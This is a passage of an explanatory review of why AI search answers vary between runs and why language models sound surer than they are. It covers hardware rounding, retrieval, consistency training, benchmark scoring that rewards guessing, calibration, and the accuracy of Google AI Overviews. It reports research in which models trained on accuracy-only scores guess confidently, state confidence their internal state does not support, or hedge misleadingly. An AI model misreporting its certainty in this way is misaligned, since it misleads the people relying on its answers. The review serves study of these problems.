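Changing the hardware can also change the answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens, and both variations disappeared with 32-bit numbers.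 That model and problem set were the most extreme case. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. Because 32-bit numbers take twice the memory, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and doing only the calculations in 32.

### Rounding and the model's own doubt

Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change which token a model picks only when another token was almost as likely. Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Reproducibility* in January 2026. They ran each exam question 50 times, in batches with other questions, and recorded how the token probabilities moved. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was the same for four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of chip.

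The explanation lies in how a model turns its raw scores into probabilities. The raw scores were about equally noisy everywhere, but the conversion dampens the noise at both ends of the scale. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

where d is the difference between their scores. If rounding raises d by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%.

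An answer's text is most likely to change where the model gave similar probabilities to several options, so some of the variation that engineers want to remove reflects the model's uncertainty. However, that uncertainty may only be about wording. For example, a model that gives similar probabilities to "Queens, New York" and "New York City" isn't uncertain about where Feynman was born.

Rounding also has little effect compared with sampling. In the ibuprofen example from the first section, two runs sampled at a temperature of 1 differed after "is" 54% of the time. If rounding moved "usually" from 60% to 62%, that figure would fall to about 53%. In a product that samples freely, nobody would notice the effect of batch-invariant kernels, which matter once the company also fixes the seed or sets the temperature to zero.

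### Searches that differ

More can vary in a search system than in a model answering from memory. As one sign of this, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* reports that turning on search raised the share of inconsistent answers on its social bias test by about six percentage points, both in the chat product and through the developer interface.

*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, the study of a deployed system at Adobe, identified the first step at which runs diverged in 8,092 pairs whose answers differed in substance. In 43.9% of the pairs, that step was the search. The number of searches sent at once in the first round alone accounted for 20.1%. For example, when asked about usage reports for administrators, the system sent four searches in one run, including one about audit logs, and three narrower ones in another. In 18.0% of the pairs, the searches matched and only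 the written answers differed, including 185 pairs whose answers contradicted each other on facts.

The Adobe researchers suggest making the number and content of the searches depend only on the question, so that the same question always leads to the same plan. They haven't tested this, and it might help less than the 43.9% figure would lead one to expect. The first difference between two runs isn't necessarily the one that changed the answer, and two runs with the same searches could still have diverged later.

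An audit of Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit discussions, gives even stronger evidence that retrieval causes answers to change. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent it 10,000 questions three times each. For questions from large communities, 89.6% of answer pairs were nearly identical when both runs retrieved the same posts. When the posts differed, only one of 8,657 pairs was. They conclude that essentially all the variation comes from retrieval. That may be right, but a system that reused some stored answers would produce much the same pattern.

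ChatGPT seems to behave differently. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared runs that used the same query and cited the same websites, the lists in the answers still had an average rank-biased overlap of only 0.82. The runs may have used different pages from the same sites, though, and the citations don't show everything the model read.

### The index, the order of passages and the product

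The same query can return different pages a month later, because websites change and search companies update their indexes and rankings. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites an audit by Kirsten and colleagues that compared results two months apart. The overlap in pages was 45% for Google's ordinary results and 18% for AI Overviews. Some of this change is desirable, since an answer about a drug should change when the drug's safety warning changes.

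The order of the retrieved passages also affects the answer. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same five passages, one of which contained the right answer, in different orders. The models' answers varied substantially, even when the passage with the right answer came first. The five passages together were under 1,000 tokens long, so the length of the text doesn't explain the variation.

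Sorting the passages in a fixed order would stop passage order from causing differences between runs, but the model might still give a wrong answer that another order would have avoided. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the model. For each question, they run all 120 possible orders, group the model's internal states into clusters and generate one answer per cluster. They then train the model to prefer right answers over wrong ones, or to say "I don't know" if the passages don't contain the answer. Averaged over three question sets and two retrieval methods, the share of responses containing the right answer rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for a Llama model and from 48.1% to 50.3% for a Qwen model.

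Answers also change because of how companies run their products. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name. Providers may also route questions to different models or test new features on some users. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the variation they found came from retrieval, writing, routing, experiments or their own method of collecting answers. OpenAI offers developers a seed setting and a code that helps them notice changes to the system, but according to Joshi and colleagues it promises only "mostly consistent" results.

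Developers deliberately vary answers through location and personalisation. If ChatGPT has a record of a user's kidney disease, its answer about ibuprofen should differ from the one it gives a user with no such record, so treating people equally can't always mean giving them the same text.

### Training a model to agree with itself

The Capital One and Maryland researchers accept that searches will vary and try to make the model less sensitive to the differences. Many companies buy search results from an outside service they can't alter, so the model is the only part they can train. Their method is Con-RAG, short for information-consistent retrieval-augmented generation.

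The researchers first measure where the inconsistency comes from. They have a language model write several paraphrases of each question and then compare three things:

- Retriever consistency is the average Jaccard index of the documents that the paraphrases retrieve.
- Generator consistency is the agreement among answers when every paraphrase gets the same documents.
- End-to-end consistency is the agreement among answers when each paraphrase gets the documents from its own search.

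The test used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on six question sets, with the temperature set to zero so that random sampling did not affect the answers. A second language model judged whether the answers conveyed the same information. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Question set | Overlap in documents | Agreement, own documents | Agreement, same documents | Agreement after training, own documents |
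|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| 2Wiki | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 | 72.3 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 | 59.3 |

Giving every paraphrase the same documents raised agreement by 9 to 22 percentage points. On all six sets, more disagreement remained than was removed. The model's sensitivity to wording therefore mattered at least as much as retrieval, unlike in the Adobe and Reddit studies. The comparison isn't exact, since those studies repeated identical questions.

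In training, the model writes four answers to each of six paraphrases. Each answer then earns a reward for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases:

reward = average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases

Comparing every answer with all 20 answers to the other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons per question. The researchers instead compare each answer with three of those 20, which takes 72. They measure similarity by word overlap, which is crude but fast. For questions with short factual answers, they add a reward for accuracy.

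After training, answers written from different documents agreed about as often as the untrained model's answers did from identical documents, or slightly more often, on five of the six sets (last column of the table). On TriviaQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference also rose, from 56% to 77%.

On the two sets that call for long answers, ELI5 and Natural Questions, the researchers rewarded the model only for giving similar answers. Accuracy, as judged by a model, rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5 and fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions, so the answers became more consistent with little or no loss of accuracy. That result isn't guaranteed, because the reward doesn't measure accuracy. If 18 of the 24 answers about ibuprofen said "usually safe", the reward would favour that answer whether or not a pharmacist would agree. The researchers warn in *Improving Consistency in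 Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* that a model can be "consistent yet unhelpful". To reduce this risk on long answers, they penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They tested only small models and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so the method's effect on a large commercial product searching the live web is unknown.

### Objections and replies

Even when the arithmetic is identical, the web can change between searches. Hydari and Iqbal observe that a seed can't keep a web page the same or prevent a search from timing out. Engineers can reply that if the company keeps the extracts that the model received, an investigator can audit an answer by feeding them in again. This works for replaying a past answer, but two people who ask a month apart may still get different answers.

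Another objection is that a deterministic system repeats its mistakes. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. If the ibuprofen system's fixed answer were dangerous for people with weak kidneys, everyone who asked would get it. An error that appears every time is at least easier to reproduce, report and fix than one that appears in three runs out of ten. But even when the model's uncertainty was high, users and outside testers would no longer see the contradictory answers that can reveal overconfidence.

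Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic inference is harmful as a general rule. In their view, a language model represents a spread of possible answers, and showing only one hides how uncertain the model is and what other answers it might give. They tested 17 models on four language tasks, comparing a single answer at temperature zero with a majority vote over ten sampled answers. When they reworded the questions, accuracy generally fell less with the vote. For Claude, accuracy on the reworded questions was 85% to 91% of its original level with the vote, and 79% to 82% with the single answer.

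This is good evidence for asking a model several times, but weak evidence against determinism. The test compares one answer with a vote over ten, and voting should help. It doesn't show that one random answer, which is what a search user normally gets, is better than one fixed answer. A deterministic system could also use voting. With fixed seeds and batch-invariant kernels, it could draw the same ten answers every time and return the same winner, along with the size of its majority. Xin and colleagues have shown that seeded sampling can be replayed exactly on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

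Joshi and colleagues make a stronger case about safety testing. A tester who sees one answer per question can miss a dangerous answer that the model gives one time in fifty. A fully deterministic product wouldn't show that answer to anyone who typed the tested question, but it might show it to someone who worded the question slightly differently.

The two sides are also closer than they seem from the paper's title, which says that deterministic inference "kills". Joshi and colleagues accept exact repeatability for debugging and for checking that updates haven't broken anything. For ordinary use, they prefer the looser goals of keeping the spread of answers the same across runs and machines, and keeping the meaning stable even if the words change. Only the second goal would help the couple with the ibuprofen question, because a system could keep a stable split of 70% "usually safe" and 30%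 "not recommended" and still give husband and wife opposite advice 42% of the time.

### What engineering can promise

A search company could already reproduce most of its past answers if it stored the queries, extracts, model version, settings and seed behind each one, and ran the model with batch-invariant kernels on the same kind of hardware. An investigator could then regenerate both ibuprofen answers and find the step where they diverged. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues wrote that deterministic inference was still used mostly for debugging and verification.

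Giving everyone the same advice is harder. The company would have to either hold the search plan and the sources constant as well, updating them when the facts change, or train a model that reaches the same conclusion from different pages. Even then, the system might return "usually safe" every time while the model still gave "not recommended" a 30% chance internally. The couple would no longer get conflicting advice, but they would have even less reason to suspect that the model was unsure.

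## The view that systems are trained to sound sure

Even if every run returned the same ibuprofen answer, it could still sound surer than it should. Researchers who see this as the deeper fault blame training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the best-known version of this argument, claims that the first stage of training makes some false answers likely, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward a model for giving those answers instead of admitting doubt.

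In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong, but someone who saw only one would have no sign of the error.

### Where the errors come from

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and it can pick up the mistakes in that text. Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model trained only on true statements would produce false ones.

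Their proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements about birthdays, half of them true and half false, and a program that has to tell which are which. Any language model can do the sorting. It accepts a statement if the probability it gives to that statement is above a fixed cut-off. The two error rates then obey an inequality:

errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in sorting − two corrections

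If the model misclassifies 10% of the answers it sorts as valid or wrong, roughly 20% or more of what it writes will be false. The figure is approximate because it leaves out two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The second measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small.

A model can learn to tell correct spellings from misspellings because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help a model guess another. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but a private person's may appear only in one obituary or not at all.

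Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts a model has missed. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, the next bird has about a one in five chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but that version did not allow for questions from a user or for the answer "I don't know".

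In the 2023 paper, "calibrated" means roughly that a model produces statements about as often as they occur in the text it learned from, although the title makes calibration in the ordinary sense sound like the problem. A program could avoid all errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. It would be uncalibrated in the paper's sense because it would no longer imitate the text, but it could still be calibrated in the ordinary sense if it reported 100% confidence in every answer it gave.

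The result about rare facts applies to models that answer from memory. It wouldn't explain a wrong answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril, since many web pages discuss that combination. A search can also find facts that appeared once or never in the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces errors, but point out that a model is still rewarded for guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

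### Why guessing wins

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This stage, called post-training, could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't, because of how developers score models.

Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer with invented details.

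OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post from September 2025, shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, even though that model gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

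The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, while "I don't know" always scores zero. The table gives the expected score for two levels of confidence.

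| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score at a 60% chance | Score at a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right should decline, and one with a 90% chance should answer. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at this threshold as 2.) Even a penalty of 1 would reverse the SimpleQA ranking, giving GPT-5-mini a score of −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, though neither model was told of any penalty before answering.

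Exam boards have long used such penalties, as in older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself and adopting it in established benchmarks. Separate tests for hallucination already exist but have little influence on the rankings developers care about.

### Telling models the penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a question an "open rubric" if it states how answers will be scored. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, since inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess freely in a quiz and be more cautious about the lift's weight limit.

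They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. When the questions included the scoring rules, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

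The experiment shows how accuracy scores can discourage developers from using a method that prevents errors. It doesn't show that such scores made the models overconfident. To test that, someone would have to train the same model twice and change only the scoring.

The models declined to answer more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not enough to fix its overconfidence.

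### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining rewards good calibration. For each token in the training text, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Over many similar cases, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token comes next.

Training that rewards only right answers can raise a model's internal confidence more than its accuracy. Suppose that, on many similar questions, a pretrained model gives answer A in 60% of runs and answer B in 40%, and that these are also the chances of each being right. The model will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gave A, it would be right 60% of the time, so the training pushes it towards always giving A, even if it learns nothing new about the questions. Internal confidence, measured by how often the runs agree, then approaches 100%, while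 accuracy rises only to about 60%.

The classic evidence for this effect is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which tested the model on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning (post-training that uses rewards). The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before this training and matched it less well afterwards. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and developers rarely publish such comparisons.

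Later evidence mostly supports this view. Yona and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which post-training made models significantly more overconfident. The negative SimpleQA scores of the four 2025 models also show overconfidence, but there is no comparison with their pretrained versions.

Post-training can nevertheless make a model better at wording doubt when asked. *MetaFaith* measures faithfulness with a score called cMFG, on which a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. With the best simple prompts, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model scored 0.53, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.60. A similar pair of Qwen models scored 0.58 and 0.61. These differences are small, but they suggest that post-training can distort a model's confidence while improving its ability to express that confidence.

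### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can report its confidence with each answer instead of deciding whether to answer, and its reward can depend on both the answer and the confidence. This only works if the scoring rule is what statisticians call proper, meaning that the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting its actual confidence. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining and the Brier score are both proper.

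Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and reports a confidence of q. Its expected Brier score, for which lower is better, is

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and is penalized by the squared gap between its reported confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average penalty is lowest, at 0.24, when it reports 60%, and rises to 0.36 when it reports 95%. Without squaring, the average penalty would be 0.48 for a report of 60% and only 0.40 for a report of 100%, so training with that rule would teach the model to overstate its confidence.

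The Brier score has a loophole when it is the only reward. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, report 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. Adding a point for a right answer closes the loophole:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, a model that honestly reports p as its confidence scores p² on average, or 0.36 at 60% and 0.81 at 90%. The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

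This reward is closely related to the penalties in the previous examples. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in an equivalent form, with 1 point for a right answer, t points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose an examiner draws t at random between 0 and 1 for each question, and the model answers whenever t is below its confidence q. Its average score over all values of t is (1 + reward)/2, where the reward is given by the formula above. Reporting honest confidence is therefore the same problem as declining at the right moments.

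A calibration reward can improve a model's calibration, but it can't supply information the model lacks. If a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, the best it can do is report its average accuracy every time. Training also needs questions with known answers, and calibration learned on trivia may not carry over to medical questions answered from live web pages. Xuan and colleagues have applied such a reward to models that search. A well-calibrated confidence score also doesn't help readers who see only a firmly worded paragraph.

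### Answering with the doubt in words

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, Yona and colleagues agree that current training favours answering over admitting doubt, but they argue that models taught to decline would withhold too many correct answers. When a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, it can avoid the 40% that are wrong only by also withholding the 60% that are right.

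The loss would be small if confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Yona and colleagues estimate that keeping it below 5% of right answers would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, well above what published methods for factual questions reach. In the simulation described earlier, the loss was about half the right answers. The researchers call the loss the "utility tax" and think companies are often unwilling to accept it.

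Yona and colleagues also cite results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the SimpleQA questions. Most leading models answer nearly every question and make many mistakes. Models that decline more questions make fewer mistakes but withhold many right answers, and no model keeps both problems low. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at detecting which facts they lack.

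Supporters of this view also cite an attempt to train models to confess their faults. The models learned to admit deliberate rule-breaking, but not hallucinations. A plausible reason is that a model has some internal record of breaking a rule, but nothing internal that distinguishes a false belief from a true one.

They propose instead that the model answer and state its doubt. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a suitably hedged wrong answer no longer counts as one. This definition could lower the number of hallucinations without making answers more accurate, but they argue that a hedged error does less harm because the reader has reason to check it. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients don't expect to know everything but trust to distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

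They also think this goal is more achievable than eliminating errors, which would require a model's answers to match the world. To express uncertainty faithfully, a model only has to match its words to its internal confidence, and that information is already in the model.

They argue that a model with access to search still needs to recognise its own uncertainty. Otherwise it will search when it has no need to, or fail to search when it should, and it will have no good way to decide what to do when a retrieved page contradicts what it learned in training. They complain that tests of final accuracy reward a model for finding the right page without checking whether it recognised that it needed one.

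### How well models word their doubt

Without special instructions, the 16 models in *MetaFaith* had average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54. They often wrote fully assertive answers even when repeated runs gave conflicting ones. Simply asking them to express uncertainty helped somewhat, raising the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each question set.

The most successful version of the MetaFaith prompt tells the model that it is very good at sensing its own certainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. The table compares how both methods and a simple request for hedges perform on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

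| Model | Method | cMFG with a simple request | cMFG with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MetaFaith prompt | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MetaFaith prompt | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MetaFaith prompt | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MetaFaith prompt | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Fine-tuning | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.71 |

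The prompting results need some caution. Hedging every claim equally would score 0.75 on cMFG, and the best MetaFaith score is no higher, so cMFG alone can't show that the prompt made models hedge in the right places. *MetaFaith* also tested a prompt that kept the encouragement to hedge but removed the part about sensing certainty. GPT-4o-mini still reached 0.69 with this prompt, so hedging instructions alone produced two-thirds of its improvement.

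Eikema and colleagues have a stronger case, because their training examples tie each hedge to the model's behaviour. They built the examples as follows:

1. The model answers each of 5,654 questions ten times.
2. For each answer, a program works out the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
3. The program turns this share into a phrase. Between 40% and 55%, the phrase is "possible". Between 55% and 70% it is "likely", and above 90% it is "certain".
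4. A second model works the phrase into the answer, and the first model trains on the result.

The training doesn't require known correct answers, because it changes only how the model describes its own consistency. On OLMo 2 13B, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three question sets. Faithfulness also improved on the two sets not used in training, to 0.76 and 0.77.

These scores may still overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used the same scale of phrases to write the training examples and to judge how sure the answers sounded. Some of the answers are also odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the fine-tuned OLMo model replied that it was "unlikely" to have been Bryan Elsley. That may faithfully reflect low confidence, but "I don't know" would have been more useful than naming someone who probably isn't the answer.

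Improving calibration does not automatically improve faithfulness, so developers who want both would have to measure each separately. *MetaFaith* also tested Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method meant to align confidence with accuracy by having the model state facts and reflect on them first. With this method, GPT-4o-mini's cMFG on PopQA dropped from 0.57 to 0.21.

### Results from newer models

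The models in the table are small or date from 2024 and early 2025, but two 2026 papers suggest that newer ones still have trouble. Liu and Cohan, whose models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that within a given set of questions, the average internal confidence behind different hedges was mostly similar.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 32B, whether an answer has a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it has. Liu and Cohan compared how each model ranked the phrases from one question set to the next, and counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. The average correlation between rankings was 0.86 for Gemini and 0.88 for Qwen. Without that category, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. A reader could reasonably take "probably" as a warning, but it doesn't necessarily mean more confidence than "possibly".

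Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the wording of those steps with a variant of cMFG, and most scores were between 0.64 and 0.78. These aren't comparable with the scores in the table, which are for final answers. An AI search system usually shows the reader the answer and at most a summary of the steps, so the study provides little evidence about how sure AI search answers sound.

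A model can sound doubtful even when its internal confidence is high. Gani and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on reasoning examples. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the trained version sounded much less sure, with average decisiveness falling from 0.80 to 0.46. Yet its internal confidence, estimated from the model's hidden states and token probabilities, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. It had learned to write phrases of hesitation and self-correction that didn't reflect its confidence, and its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. MetaFaith-style prompts made reasoning models more accurate but left their faithfulness almost unchanged.

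Yona and colleagues had been more hopeful, citing studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. Those studies and the one by Gani and colleagues may all be right, since a model could learn to report a good confidence figure at the end while writing misleading hedges along the way.

### Doubts about wording the doubt

The most basic problem is that a confident answer can faithfully reflect the model's certainty and still be wrong, as when a bad web page misleads every run in the same way. Post-training can add to such errors. If rewarding right answers turns a 60–40 split between answers into near-unanimity, a firmly worded answer becomes more faithful but no more accurate. Yona and colleagues therefore want training methods that preserve the pretrained model's uncertainty, and they list this as an unsolved problem.

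It is also unclear which measure of a model's internal confidence its wording should match. Gani and colleagues used three estimates, based on hidden states, token probabilities and repeated sampling, and these often disagreed about the same text. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated sampling. This weakens the claim that models can express uncertainty faithfully because they already contain the information. A model may contain several conflicting signals, and someone has to choose which one its wording should follow. For search users, agreement across repeated samples seems the natural choice, because it indicates whether asking again might bring a different answer.

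Some researchers think models hold more information about which of their answers are true than current methods can extract. They think better methods would let models decline to answer when unsure while withholding far fewer correct answers. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for obscure facts, but they think such methods are worth looking for.

Hedges are also imprecise. Eikema and colleagues took their scale from a review of how people translate phrases into probabilities, and any such scale is an average. *MetaFaith* notes that people use hedges differently across cultures, languages and contexts, and its tests were all in English. Numbers would be more exact, but Kalai and colleagues point out that they can sound absurd, as when a model says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

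A hedge might omit what the reader needs most, even if everyone understands it the same way. Yona and colleagues distinguish doubt about what the user means from doubt about the facts, and want models to indicate which applies. In the ibuprofen case, "probably safe" is less useful than "usually safe if your kidneys are healthy, but ask a pharmacist if you're not sure they are". The second answer includes the source of the doubt and what to do about it, but including this information doesn't improve an answer's cMFG or Brier score.

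Users may prefer assured answers. If so, training on their ratings would teach models to sound sure, and a company that added hedges might lose customers. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be limited to the doubtful detail, such as a single date, and needn't slow the reader down. Human raters preferred *MetaFaith*'s answers to ones produced by a simple request to hedge 83% of the time. This shows that people like well-placed hedges better than clumsy ones, but it doesn't test whether they prefer hedged answers to assured ones.

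According to OpenAI's 2025 post, the Model Spec, its public guide to model behaviour, says that indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues (2026) call this guidance a "vague ranking" that puts a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a right answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, a developer could satisfy the ranking with a penalty of 0.01 for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile at any confidence above about 1%, or with a penalty of 99, which makes it worthwhile only above 99%.

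## The view that accurate answers with links are enough

Hedges and repeatable answers would matter less if nearly every answer were right and readers could check the rest. Google defends AI Overviews in roughly these terms. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company works to ensure that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information". Google says that an overview, like ordinary results, can occasionally miss context or misread a page, but that "people can dig deeper and verify".

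Google also argues that the overviews "generally don't hallucinate" the way other products built on language models might, because the model writes from retrieved pages, according to a passage quoted by Xu and colleagues. When an overview is wrong, Google says it improves the text. In a Munich lawsuit over false statements about two publishers, the company argued that machine learning had already revised the disputed answer. For the remaining errors, Google relies on a general notice, quoted in Popular Science's *Study*, a magazine report on the accuracy of AI Overviews: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses."

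On this view, an answer doesn't have to include a confidence level. Readers only need to know that the answers are usually right and where to check them when a mistake would matter.

### How often the answers are right

Some of the best evidence for Google comes from a study that its critics quote. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, did the study at the request of the *New York Times*. According to Popular Science's report on it, AI Overviews are correct and reputably sourced nine times out of ten, but still produce tens of millions of questionable answers an hour.

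*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi entered SimpleQA's short factual questions into Google and saved each AI Overview with the passages it cited. GPT-5 compared each overview with the reference answer, and Oumi's own model checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. People checked a small sample of both models' verdicts. Oumi kept only the overviews for which it could find every linked passage, which left 1,609 overviews written with Gemini 3.

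The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of answers were correct with Gemini 2 in October 2025 and 91% with Gemini 3 in February 2026. On the 158 questions Oumi could assess with both versions, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%. That is a gain of about eight questions, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than the percentages suggest.

Google thinks the study has "serious holes", according to The Decoder. A spokesperson called most of the examples "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". Google also objected that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. It prefers a version with fact-checked answers and about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two sets.

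If Google is right on both points, the true accuracy is probably above 91%. SimpleQA is a hard test, but each of its questions has one short, settled answer. Many real searches, including the one about ibuprofen, have no such answer, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how well AI Overviews handle them.

The hourly count of errors is less reliable than the accuracy figure. Five trillion searches a year with a 9% error rate would produce about 50 million wrong answers an hour if every search showed an AI Overview, but Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of their queries. At that rate, the total would be about 7 million an hour. Both estimates assume that AI Overviews are wrong as often on everyday searches as on SimpleQA questions.

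### How often the cited pages support them

Oumi's 91% figure covers correctness alone, so the phrase "correct and reputably sourced" misdescribes it. Only 39% of the overviews were correct and had every claim supported by the cited passages. Another 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim.

On the 158 paired questions, support fell as accuracy rose. The share of overviews that were correct and fully supported dropped from 52% with Gemini 2 to 38% with Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers readers could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%. According to Webb, 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 answers, so the shares of correct answers would be about 42% and 60%.

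Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test of support. Their 55,393 trending queries, which they sent between 13 March and 21 April 2026, covered 19 subject categories and returned 7,583 AI Overviews. Their check had three steps:

1. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single factual claims and rewrote them so that each made sense alone.
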